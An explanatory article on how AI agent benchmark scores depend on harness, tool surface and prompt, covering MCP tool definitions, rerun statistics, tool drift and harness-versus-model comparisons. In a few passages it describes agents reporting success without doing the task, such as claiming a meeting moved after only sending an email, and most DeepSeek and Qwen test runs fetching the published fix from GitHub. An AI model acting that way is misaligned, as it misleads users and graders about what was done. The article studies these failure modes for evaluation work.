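# Benchmarking AI agents across real tools: what a test on one task, one tool set and one prompt can and cannot show

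## What does an agent benchmark score measure?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A tool can be a web search, a database query, a terminal command or a request to someone's calendar. The model only produces text, so every agent also needs software around the model, called a harness or, in many papers, a scaffold. The harness supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tool definitions, runs the tools in a loop, manages which text stays in the model's input, and applies the rules for stopping.

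An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a way to check whether the agent succeeded, and the score is usually the share of tasks it completed successfully. SWE-bench, for example, has over 2,000 programming tasks, and WebArena has 812 tasks on copies of well-known kinds of website. The score applies to a whole configuration, which is one model in one harness with one tool surface, one prompt and fixed settings. The tool surface is everything the agent can call in that setting, including the names, descriptions, parameters, outputs and errors it sees. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that an evaluation tests the harness and the model together. Leaderboards often print the score beside the name of a model, which can make it look like a fact about the model alone.

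### One run, from prompt to grade

A user might ask an agent to "move tomorrow's meeting with Ana to Friday." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent Codex would handle such a message, and other harnesses follow the same basic loop. The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains general instructions, the tool definitions, a description of which files and networks the agent may use, a note on the working directory, and finally the user's message. A calendar agent would also need today's date, or a tool for finding it, to work out which day "tomorrow" is.

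The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. For Ana's meeting, the first call might fetch tomorrow's events. The output would include an identifier for each event, and the model would copy the meeting's identifier into a second call that changes the date.

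An agent can make hundreds of calls in this way, and each one lengthens the prompt. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history passes a length threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Late in a long run, the model's information about its earlier steps therefore depends partly on how the harness condensed them.

The loop stops when the model writes a message without requesting a tool. A harness may also end a run when it reaches a limit on time, steps or money. Then a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A careful grader for the calendar task would check that the meeting with Ana is now on Friday at its original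 time with the same guests, and that nothing else in the calendar has changed. A grader that read only the last message would pass an agent that wrote "Done" without changing the calendar.

### How the model finds out what it can call

A tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a tool schema, a machine-readable specification of the tool's parameters and their types. The schema of a rescheduling tool might require an event identifier and a new starting time, both as text, and allow an optional yes-or-no value for notifying the guests. The model has little other information about the tool, and the definitions can be poor. One of Bolin's examples is a weather tool that is named `get-forecast`, is described as "Get weather alerts for a US state", and requires a latitude and longitude. The description conflicts with the name and parameters, so a model that needs a forecast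 for Lisbon cannot tell from the definition which is right.

Some harnesses have built-in tool definitions. Others fetch them from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard published in 2024. The client, the part of the harness that communicates with servers, requests the definitions with the method `tools/list`. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Google's *MCP Reference* for its calendar server gives one short request that fetches the specification of every tool on the server.

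Under older versions of the protocol, the client and server complete a handshake before the client asks for the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) describes the steps: the client sends an `initialize` request, the server responds, and the client confirms. The protocol's maintainers removed this handshake in the July 28, 2026 revision, as they announced on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Each request now carries its own version number, and a client may ask about the server's capabilities beforehand but need not. Both forms remain in use. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the official TypeScript software for building clients still opens with the old handshake by default.

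Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification, allows two kinds of variation that matter when comparing scores. First, a server may change its tools over time and offer different tools to users with different permissions, so the server's name does not establish which tools an agent had. Second, harnesses may handle some errors differently. If a tool rejects a date because it is in the past, the client should pass the explanation to the model, which can then correct its call. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the client may pass on the error or withhold it, so two harnesses can both comply with the standard while only one shows the model why its call failed.

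### One request on three tool surfaces

Suppose a benchmark's designer writes two tools for the calendar task, `find_events` and `reschedule_event`. The designer has then already made most of the choices about method, and most of the errors the agent can still make concern the request itself. It can pick the wrong one of two meetings with Ana, take "Friday" to mean Friday of next week, get the time zone wrong, or report success without calling `reschedule_event`. It cannot delete the meeting or write to anyone, because neither tool does that.

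An agent could get the same request while using Workspace MCP, an open-source server for Google's office services that lists 111 tools across 12 services. Seven of the tools are for the calendar, and none of them has the word "move" in its name or short description. The word does appear for tools that handle to-do items, files and spreadsheet rows. The right choice is `manage_event`, which creates, updates or deletes an event depending on its arguments. But the agent could use it to create a second meeting on Friday and leave the first in place, or to delete the original and create a new one, losing the guests' replies. It could also choose `manage_focus_time` and block out Friday for solitary work, or use `send_gmail_message` to propose Friday to Ana and then tell the user that the meeting has moved. Any of these calls could run without an error message.

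The larger tool set also makes some good behavior possible. The agent can use `query_freebusy` to check whether Ana is free on Friday, which it cannot do with the two purpose-built tools. Whoever starts the server can also change the test without changing the task. If they turn on a read-only setting, the server filters out the tools that write, and the correct response is then to tell the user that the agent cannot move the meeting.

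On the third surface, the agent has a single tool, a command line. Google released `gws`, a command-line program for its office services, in early March 2026, according to heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal*. The calendar commands in Google's *gws-calendar*, an instruction file for agents, include `events move`, which is the wrong command for this task even though its name matches the user's request. According to Google's *Events* reference, the "move" method transfers an event to a different calendar and so changes its organizer. It requires a destination calendar, and an agent that fills in one of the user's other calendars can get a successful result while the meeting stays on tomorrow's date.

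The right command is `events patch`, which changes only the fields the agent supplies. But according to Google's *Events* reference, a separate setting for that method determines which guests are notified, so the agent can reschedule the meeting correctly and still not notify Ana. Another command, `calendars clear`, is a few lines away in the list and deletes every event on the user's primary calendar. The agent can also make general command-line mistakes, like misplacing a quotation mark. But it can use `gws schema` to look up what a command requires before running it, and an agent that did this for `events move` would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

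### What repetition proves

Suppose that the agent moves the meeting correctly with the two purpose-built tools, once. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n successes in n attempts is pⁿ. The usual one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a perfect record would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

The lower bound on the success rate is 5% after one success in one trial, because an agent that fails 19 times out of 20 would produce that result one time in 20. The bound rises to about 86% after 20 successes in 20 trials, and reaching 95% takes 59 successes without a failure.

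A user who relies on an agent every day cares whether it succeeds consistently. Pass^k measures this as the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time therefore has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is almost 1 for the same agent over eight attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one good result is enough, as when a programmer can test several proposed solutions and keep one that works. Pass@k makes little sense for an agent that acts on a real calendar, because each failed attempt may leave something to repair.

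The lower bounds on pass^8 are much less comforting than the bounds on a single attempt:

| Successes without a failure | 95% lower bound, single attempt | Corresponding bound on pass^8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | about 0% |
| 5 | 55% | 1% |
| 10 | 74% | 9% |
| 20 | 86% | 30% |
| 59 | 95% | 67% |
| 299 | 99% | 92% |

These figures are for one task. Across a benchmark, the average score alone does not determine pass^k. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its average score and its average pass^8 are both 90%, whereas raising 90% to the eighth power would give 43%. Testers therefore have to repeat each task and look at its results separately.

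All of this applies only to reruns of the same configuration on the same tasks. The 20 successes came from `find_events` and `reschedule_event`. The agent was not tested on the tool surface where it must choose between `manage_event` and `manage_focus_time`, or on the one where it can type `events move`. Another thousand reruns would narrow the uncertainty about the two-tool surface, but the calculation would still give no bound for the other two surfaces. Estimating those scores requires trials on those surfaces, or evidence about how much scores vary between tool surfaces.

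Researchers distinguish internal, construct and external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a test supports its own causal conclusion, for instance that one agent outscored another because it had the better model. Engineers at Anthropic have noticed, without measuring it formally, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because the model service responds more slowly in busy periods. The scores of two models tested at different hours might differ for that reason alone. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is meant to measure. A grader that accepts the word "Done" as proof of success would undermine it. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions in which it was obtained, so rerunning the test under the same conditions does not establish it.

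### How benchmarks came to fix the tools and the prompt

Early agent benchmarks mostly held the tools and the prompt constant, and there were good reasons to do so. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a critique that first appeared in 2024, documents the difficulties of the period. Some of the benchmarks then used for agents, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, came from tests of plain language models, in which the tester gives the model a fixed text and checks the text it returns. Three HumanEval problems lacked the example tests that several agents relied on. The developers of two agents dropped those problems, the developers of a third wrote the missing tests, and a public leaderboard ranked the results together. When Kapoor and colleagues reran published agents up to five times, many of the reported scores were higher than the best rerun.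 With this much accidental variation, deliberately varying the tools would have made the scores even harder to interpret.

Cost was another reason to test with only one set of tools. SWE-agent, a harness for programming tasks, had a limit of $4 per task, so one pass through the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000. Few teams could afford to repeat that for error bars, let alone for a second set of tools. Reproducibility was a further reason. Live websites change from week to week, so WebArena used clones of six of them. The clones did not give testers full control, because the Reddit clone limited how often an agent could post, which made posting tasks more likely to fail when run one after another.

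Developers can also tailor an agent too closely to fixed test conditions. In 2024 the leading agent on WebArena, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the WebArena paper. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had written policies for specific WebArena tasks. To open a user's profile on the Reddit clone, for example, STeP added a fixed ending to the web address. This was sensible for tasks known in advance, but it would stop working if the site reorganized its addresses.

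As a remedy, they propose hiding some of the test material from developers, and the more general the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the more the hidden material should differ from the public part. Of the 33 agent benchmarks they surveyed, 8 had a suitable hidden set or at least a stated plan for one. For an agent meant to do one kind of task on a website, they argue, the hidden set should include changes the site might plausibly undergo. WebArena included no such changes, so a high score there did not show whether the agent would still find the profile page after a redesign.

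## How do the tools agents meet in use differ from the tools in benchmarks?

A designer who wants to include plausible changes in a hidden test, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, first has to know what tools are like outside benchmarks. Public MCP servers are the easiest to study because researchers can download them in bulk. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected the source code of 124,267 server projects from 17 online marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions. Benchmarks built on real MCP servers contain far fewer tools. By the same paper's count, MCP-Universe has 133 tools from 11 servers, MCP-Atlas has 220 from 36, MCP-Bench has 250 from 28, and LiveMCPBench has 527 from 70.

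A small benchmark could still represent the public tools well if its designers picked the tools at random. But they mostly choose servers by hand, and they have practical reasons to prefer servers that start reliably, need no password and return results stable enough to grade.

### How many published servers work

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly selected 400 servers from the official MCP registry, a public catalog, in August 2026. A program tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake, 150 (37.5%) never started, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. The same program connected to 16 (66.7%) of 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers.

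Because the hand-picked set has so few servers, the 95% confidence interval for its figure runs from about 47% to 82%, and the true gap between the two sets could be close to zero or above 30 points. The 48.8% is also a lower bound, because Afsar did not retry temporary failures. A server that supported only the July 2026 revision of the protocol, which has no handshake, would also have counted as a failure, though few developers are likely to have dropped the older versions within a month. A person who installs a server that never starts will usually notice and choose another, so these servers are more of a problem for researchers who sample the registry than for agents in use.

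The 195 working servers listed 2,766 tools between them. The median server had 8 tools, one in twenty had 46 or more, and the largest had 300. None of the tools had a fatal schema fault, such as an invalid type or a malformed parameter list, so benchmarks with well-formed schemas are realistic in this respect.

Optional information is much less complete. A tool definition can include safety annotations, which indicate, for example, whether the tool only reads data or can also destroy it. In the random draw, 58.8% of tools had no annotations, against 41.5% in the hand-picked set, and Afsar concludes that hand-picking makes the public tools look better than they are. But Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, found no annotations on 82% of 1,856 tools from 100 servers that ranked high in GitHub stars, so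 popularity evidently does not guarantee annotations. The percentages are also less precise than you would expect from the number of tools, because every server in the random draw annotated either all of its tools or none, so a few large servers can change the total a lot.

Shi and colleagues found that only 234 of their 1,856 tools, about 13%, had an output schema, which specifies the form of the result. For the rest, the model has to learn the form from the description, if the description states it, or by calling the tool.

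### Similar tools and colliding names

Afsar also compared the 2,766 real tools with the tool lists of two benchmarks, BFCL and UltraTool. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model produces the right tool call for a request. UltraTool also tests tool use. Each task in these datasets comes with its own list of tool definitions.

For every tool he joined the name to the full description and turned the text into a list of numbers, one for each word or two-word phrase, with more weight on rarer ones. The similarity of two tools is then the cosine of the angle between their lists a and b:

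similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. After removing exact repeats, Afsar counted a tool as a near-duplicate if its similarity to any other tool in the collection was at least 0.70.

| Collection | Definitions as released | Exact repeats | Near-duplicates among the rest | Near-duplicates on a different server or in a different task |
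|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real MCP tools | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| BFCL v4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% | 16.4% |
| UltraTool (English) | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The exact repeats come mostly from the format, since a benchmark that gives the same tool in fifty tasks lists it fifty times. Counting the definitions in these releases therefore greatly overestimates how many different tools they contain. The near-duplicates in BFCL reduce its variety further. UltraTool has fewer near-duplicates than the real servers do, so this problem is specific to BFCL.

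The comparison has other limits. It includes only servers that users install on their own machines through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. These made up 30.7% of the registry. It also leaves out BFCL's multi-turn tasks, whose tool definitions are in separate files. Real servers have about 14 tools each, while BFCL tasks have fewer than 2 after repeats are removed, so excluding pairs from the same server or task removes much less from BFCL. This does not explain the zero for real tools, because nearly all possible pairs of real tools are on different servers.

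The method's most serious limit is that it compares words, so it cannot recognize that two tools do the same thing if their descriptions differ. Tang and colleagues grouped tools by function, using language models and text similarity, and found 18 that send a message through Gmail, with names such as `send_gmail_message`, `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. Of the tools they could classify, 98.5% had at least one other tool in the same functional group, and 74.1% had at least 20. In a check of a random sample, 85% of pairs from the same group were comparable, so some of these matches are wrong. Even so, public tools overlap heavily in function, though their descriptions differ.

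*Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 Microsoft survey of 1,470 servers from two other catalogs, also found that 775 of 12,643 tools, about 6%, shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common shared name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. This is compatible with Afsar's finding of no near-duplicates between servers, because the two studies used different samples and Microsoft compared only names, while Afsar compared names together with full descriptions. A `search` tool for web pages and another for a company's support tickets would share a name but little of the remaining text.

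When a user connects an agent to two servers that each have a tool named `search`, a call to `search` could refer to either one. Harnesses handle this differently. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's library for building agents stops with an error, while Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code adds a unique prefix to each name.

Name collisions are a simple case of what Microsoft calls tool-space interference, where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own reduce overall effectiveness together. Interference can cause a task to fail, make a run longer or more expensive, or make recovery from errors worse. Microsoft's main example is Magentic-One, its own system of cooperating agents, which can already browse the web and use a command line. Adding the GitHub MCP server gives the system a third way to work with a code repository. Changing the branch, or working version, in the browser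 does not change it on the command line, so one agent may edit a different branch from the one another agent just selected. A benchmark that offers only one route to the repository cannot produce this error. Microsoft's survey counted conditions that make interference possible but did not measure how often it disrupts a task.

### Long outputs and errors without a flag

To see what tools return, Microsoft had the language model GPT-4.1 write a test plan for each server and then ran the calls. Across 1,312 tools that it called successfully, the median output was 98 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The tool with the longest output averaged 557,766 tokens, more than the input limit of many models at the time, and 16 tools returned over 128,000. Because the harness adds each output to the prompt, one such call can push out the earlier history or end the run. Most tools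 had simple parameters, but a few had extremely complex ones. For one tool, the model had to fill in structures nested 20 levels deep.

Errors were more widespread. An MCP server can flag a result as an error, but GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of 5,983 results without that flag (59%) described an error in their text. One search tool returned only "error: job", and another tool returned the advice to "retry with 0 or fewer IDs". A harness that relied on the flag to detect failures would have counted all of these as successes. The rate in normal use is probably lower, because a model invented the test calls and many servers require credentials that the testers did not have.

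### Valid definitions with wrong descriptions

A tool definition can follow the schema format and still mislead the model, as with the weather tool in Bolin's article, whose name and description conflict. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,831 MCP servers for such faults and found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449, almost a third, and missing descriptions of the returned value in 3,093. Repeated tool names affected 73%. They attribute this to developers writing the code first and the description last.

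In the 100 popular servers that Shi and colleagues examined, 65% of the tool descriptions stated only the basic function, with no conditions or limits on use. Parameter descriptions were better, and 77% of the tools included some constraints in them. An agent using these servers has to guess much more than it would in a benchmark whose designer wrote clear descriptions for every tool.

### Tools that change after publication

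Interface drift is a change in a deployed tool's names, parameters or outputs while its purpose stays the same. A change in the tool's behavior can be just as important and harder to notice. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's MCP server. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a request to create a code repository that gives only a name, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public and 1.4.0 makes it private. An agent that expected the private default while connected to version 1.3.0 would create a public repository without getting an error, and a grader that checked only whether the repository existed would pass the agent.

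Keeping a server's version fixed prevents some changes in how its tools behave, but not all. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the version numbers stayed the same, three of them after a reinstall. A version number usually covers only the server's own code, so the libraries it installs and the online service behind it can still change.

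The larger studies of drift use the registry's records, which contain a short description of each server, its packages and its web address. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the published versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. At least one of the three fields had changed in 51.1% of them, or about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry. Of the multi-version servers, 40.6% had changed silently, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were rewritten descriptions and may have been harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2%, moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server.

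Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that changes were heavily concentrated. On a typical day about 1.47% of entries changed. If every server were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

The measured share was 11.9%. The calculation fails because the same servers change repeatedly. Among servers observed long enough to compare, three-quarters never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. A benchmark that copies a random set of public servers will therefore match most of their registry entries a month later, but a few entries will have changed several times.

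Neither study measures how often the tools themselves change, because the registry does not record tool definitions. A developer can rename every parameter on a server without altering its registry entry. Chen and colleagues observed the tools directly, but 16 servers are too few to estimate a general rate reliably.

### Which published tools people use

The average published tool may differ greatly from the average tool in use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools and has download counts for about a fifth of their servers. Official servers, published by companies such as GitHub and Stripe, accounted for fewer than 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. If company servers have fewer faults than amateur ones, which seems likely, the surveys of published servers overstate how often agents encounter these faults.

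The downloads also show a change in what agents do. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools that modify something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools for operating a browser or a computer. A benchmark of mostly lookups would not have captured this change.

Software work accounts for 67% of the tools in Stein's collection and 90% of the downloads, whereas Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools in software development. At least part of the difference comes from how the tools were categorized. Stein matched tools to the tasks of human occupations, with one broad group for computer work, while Tang and colleagues used 18 functional domains that separate infrastructure, data and the web from software development.

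Download counts record installations, so they can misstate how much a server is used. An automated system that reinstalls a server on every new machine adds to the count, while a server that users reach over the internet may add nothing. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) instead examined the configuration files of public software projects. They found 9,200 entries that specify which servers an agent should connect to, and matched 5,975 of them to known servers. These entries record a developer's choice more directly than a download does, but they do not show whether an agent ever called the tools.

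Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 actual tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's developer interface. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field had more than a few percent. The sample covers only Anthropic's models, and it gives more weight to agents that make many calls in one job.

### Agents inside companies

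Public registries do not include the systems that companies build for themselves, so the main evidence about those comes from asking the builders. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, and not everyone answered every question, so the percentages are rough.

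The agents studied work under much closer supervision than an agent in a typical benchmark, which runs to the end by itself. Of 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Of the 31 systems with an answer about evaluation, 74% relied on human checks, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark.

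The tools were often private or restricted. One team built separate tools and dialogue for each client, which made a standard benchmark impractical. Another team's agent could report faults in running software but not change the software. It had access only through a wrapper, a simplified interface that hides the details of the real system. Agents in 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data, which a public benchmark cannot contain. Teams in 17 of the 20 interview cases had also written their own harness, although 61% of the surveyed systems used an agent framework.

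Anthropic's sample of calls shows a similar pattern. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls overall, but in 67% of those for complex tasks and 87% of those for the simplest ones. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from the text around them, and could not tell whether a safeguard existed elsewhere in the customer's system or whether an action was real or simulated.

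These figures may already be dated, because people are letting agents work for longer. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted working time rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The restrictions on tools may last longer than the limits on steps, because they also protect data. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, so two colleagues who type the same request may get agents with different tool access.

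## How much does the score change when only the harness changes?

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own harness, so agents in production usually run in different software from the agents tested for published scores. Some researchers have found that changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model does, while others have found that a new harness changes little except the cost.

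### The case for a large effect

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. Part of their evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the model Grok 4 solved 58.6% in the SWE-agent harness and 72% to 75% in the harness of its developer, xAI, which the paper reports as a gain of 14 to 16 points. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, the scores of six leading models spanned only 4.9 points when all ran in the same harness.

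Those two figures come from different benchmarks, so comparing them is misleading. A fairer comparison uses only SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the shared harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is still about twice the range of the six models' scores. But different teams produced these results, probably with different amounts of tuning, and we can't tell from the scores which part of the harness made the difference.

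Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with three models, three harnesses and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal harness could not shorten the history or retry a failed call. The improved harness could do both. The full harness also checked the model's work at every step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Tasks solved (%) | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
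|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimal harness | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved harness | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full harness | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.4 averages 59%, for example, so its variance across harnesses is (4² + 0.5² + 4.5²)/3 = 12.17. The average variance is 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8.

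This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses the researchers chose, and they do not present 7.8 as a universal figure. Their models were close together on a leaderboard, which keeps the variance across models small, while their harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate. With one much weaker model in the grid, the ratio could easily fall below 1. They also count six reversals in the order of two models, out of nine possible, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt in 200. The firmest result is that moving from the bare harness to the full one raised the scores of all three models, by 8.5 to 13 points.

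Scores vary less between finished products. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Goose, on 300 tasks from office work and software development. Each task has three to seven parts, and a program gives credit for each part the agent finishes. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the models. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

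Part of the Qwen gap comes from the tools each harness offers. Goose has a command line and a tool for reading images, but no separate tool for reading text files. In 261 runs in Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, 68 of them to `read` or `read_file`. Other models in Goose read the files through the command line. OpenCode has a `read` tool, and Qwen made no calls to missing tools there. But these calls affected only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap. In some other Goose runs, Qwen made the key decisions correctly but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan.

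Tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules, comes with four harness variants, and the tester chooses one with a single setting. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that changing this setting moved one model's success rate by 0.267 and changed the ranking of the three models tested.

But each rate comes from one attempt at 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. A sign test measures how often a fair coin would give a result this one-sided. Even in the most favorable case, where only those four tasks changed, p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also say that rerun noise is about as large as the differences.

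### A rerun as the yardstick

Scores vary even when the same harness is run again, so a comparison should check whether a new harness changes the score by more than that. Most earlier comparisons did not, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). It cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran each configuration ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was over 1.5 points. Harness-Bench ran each combination only once. If the standard deviation there were 1.5 points, the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would differ by about 4 points on average (2.7 standard deviations) by chance. Noise could therefore account for much of the smaller gaps in Harness-Bench, but it is a less likely explanation for the results of the weakest harness, Nanobot, which came last with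 six of the ten models.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. They reran every model in at least one harness, and five models in all three, with nothing changed. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 others. The agents had no internet access, because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs in early trials with access had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

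On the 45 hard tasks, two identical runs gave different outcomes on 13% of tasks at the median. Two runs of the same model in different harnesses also differed on 13%, while two models in the same harness differed on 26%. The harness also had little effect on which files the agent edited. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, the overlap was 0.80 between reruns, 0.79 between harnesses and 0.74 between models.

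Even if switching harnesses changes as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness, the two harnesses may not be equally good. Reruns should turn about as many passes into fails as fails into passes, while a better harness could turn mostly fails into passes. Liu and Han therefore estimated the differences in pass rate on the larger set, with a 90% interval for each. Of the twelve differences between two harnesses on one model, eight had intervals entirely within 5 points of zero. The difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, averaged over four models, was 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This interval supports a bound of 2 points only on the average difference, not on the difference for each model.

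The other four differences involve OpenCode with one of the two Qwen models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses, probably in part because of a limit on the length of a single model response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits the explanation but is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

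OpenCode had the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It passed 27 of the hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, which put OpenCode 14 points ahead. On the larger set, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with the same model.

That model's results also show why a single run is not enough. In the first run on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had made only the second run could have reported a harness effect in good faith.

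The experiment could miss real differences between harnesses, especially on the hard tasks, where a harness might be expected to matter most. The test for two single runs uses only the tasks where one run succeeds and the other fails, about 6 of the 45. If the same harness succeeds on all six, p is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, but if it succeeds on only five, p rises to 0.22. The test would therefore detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. On the larger set, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Liu and Han could still miss a 3-point advantage for one harness with a particular model.

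They also tested two other kinds of work, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On spreadsheet editing, their intervals exclude differences of more than 2 points between harnesses. On data analysis, Claude Code came first of the three harnesses in one run and last in the next.

### Larger comparisons of models and harnesses

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in its developer's own harness and in a shared one, Terminus-2. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451, 5.2 times the range of 0.087 for harnesses. The range for models depends on which ones are chosen, and including small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano widened it. If scores run from 0 to 1, the harness range is almost 9 percentage points, which is more than the gap between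 many leading models.

Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 difficult tasks from these benchmarks, shows how this can affect a ranking. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in Claude Code and 15.9% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 is ahead if both models use their own harness or both use the shared one, but slightly behind if it runs in Terminus-2 and Opus runs in Claude Code. The 8.5-point gap between GPT-5.5's two scores is only seven tasks, each attempted once, but a real difference would have plausible causes. Across the models, 42% of runs in Terminus-2 ran out of time, against 26% in the other harnesses, and Terminus-2 lacks built-in tools for images and the web.

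Six other models used Claude Code as their alternative to Terminus-2. Three did slightly worse in it, two did equally well and one did slightly better. Running them in Claude Code cost roughly 4 to 12 times as much. Some of the extra cost may be because the service that ran these models often failed to reuse text it had already processed.

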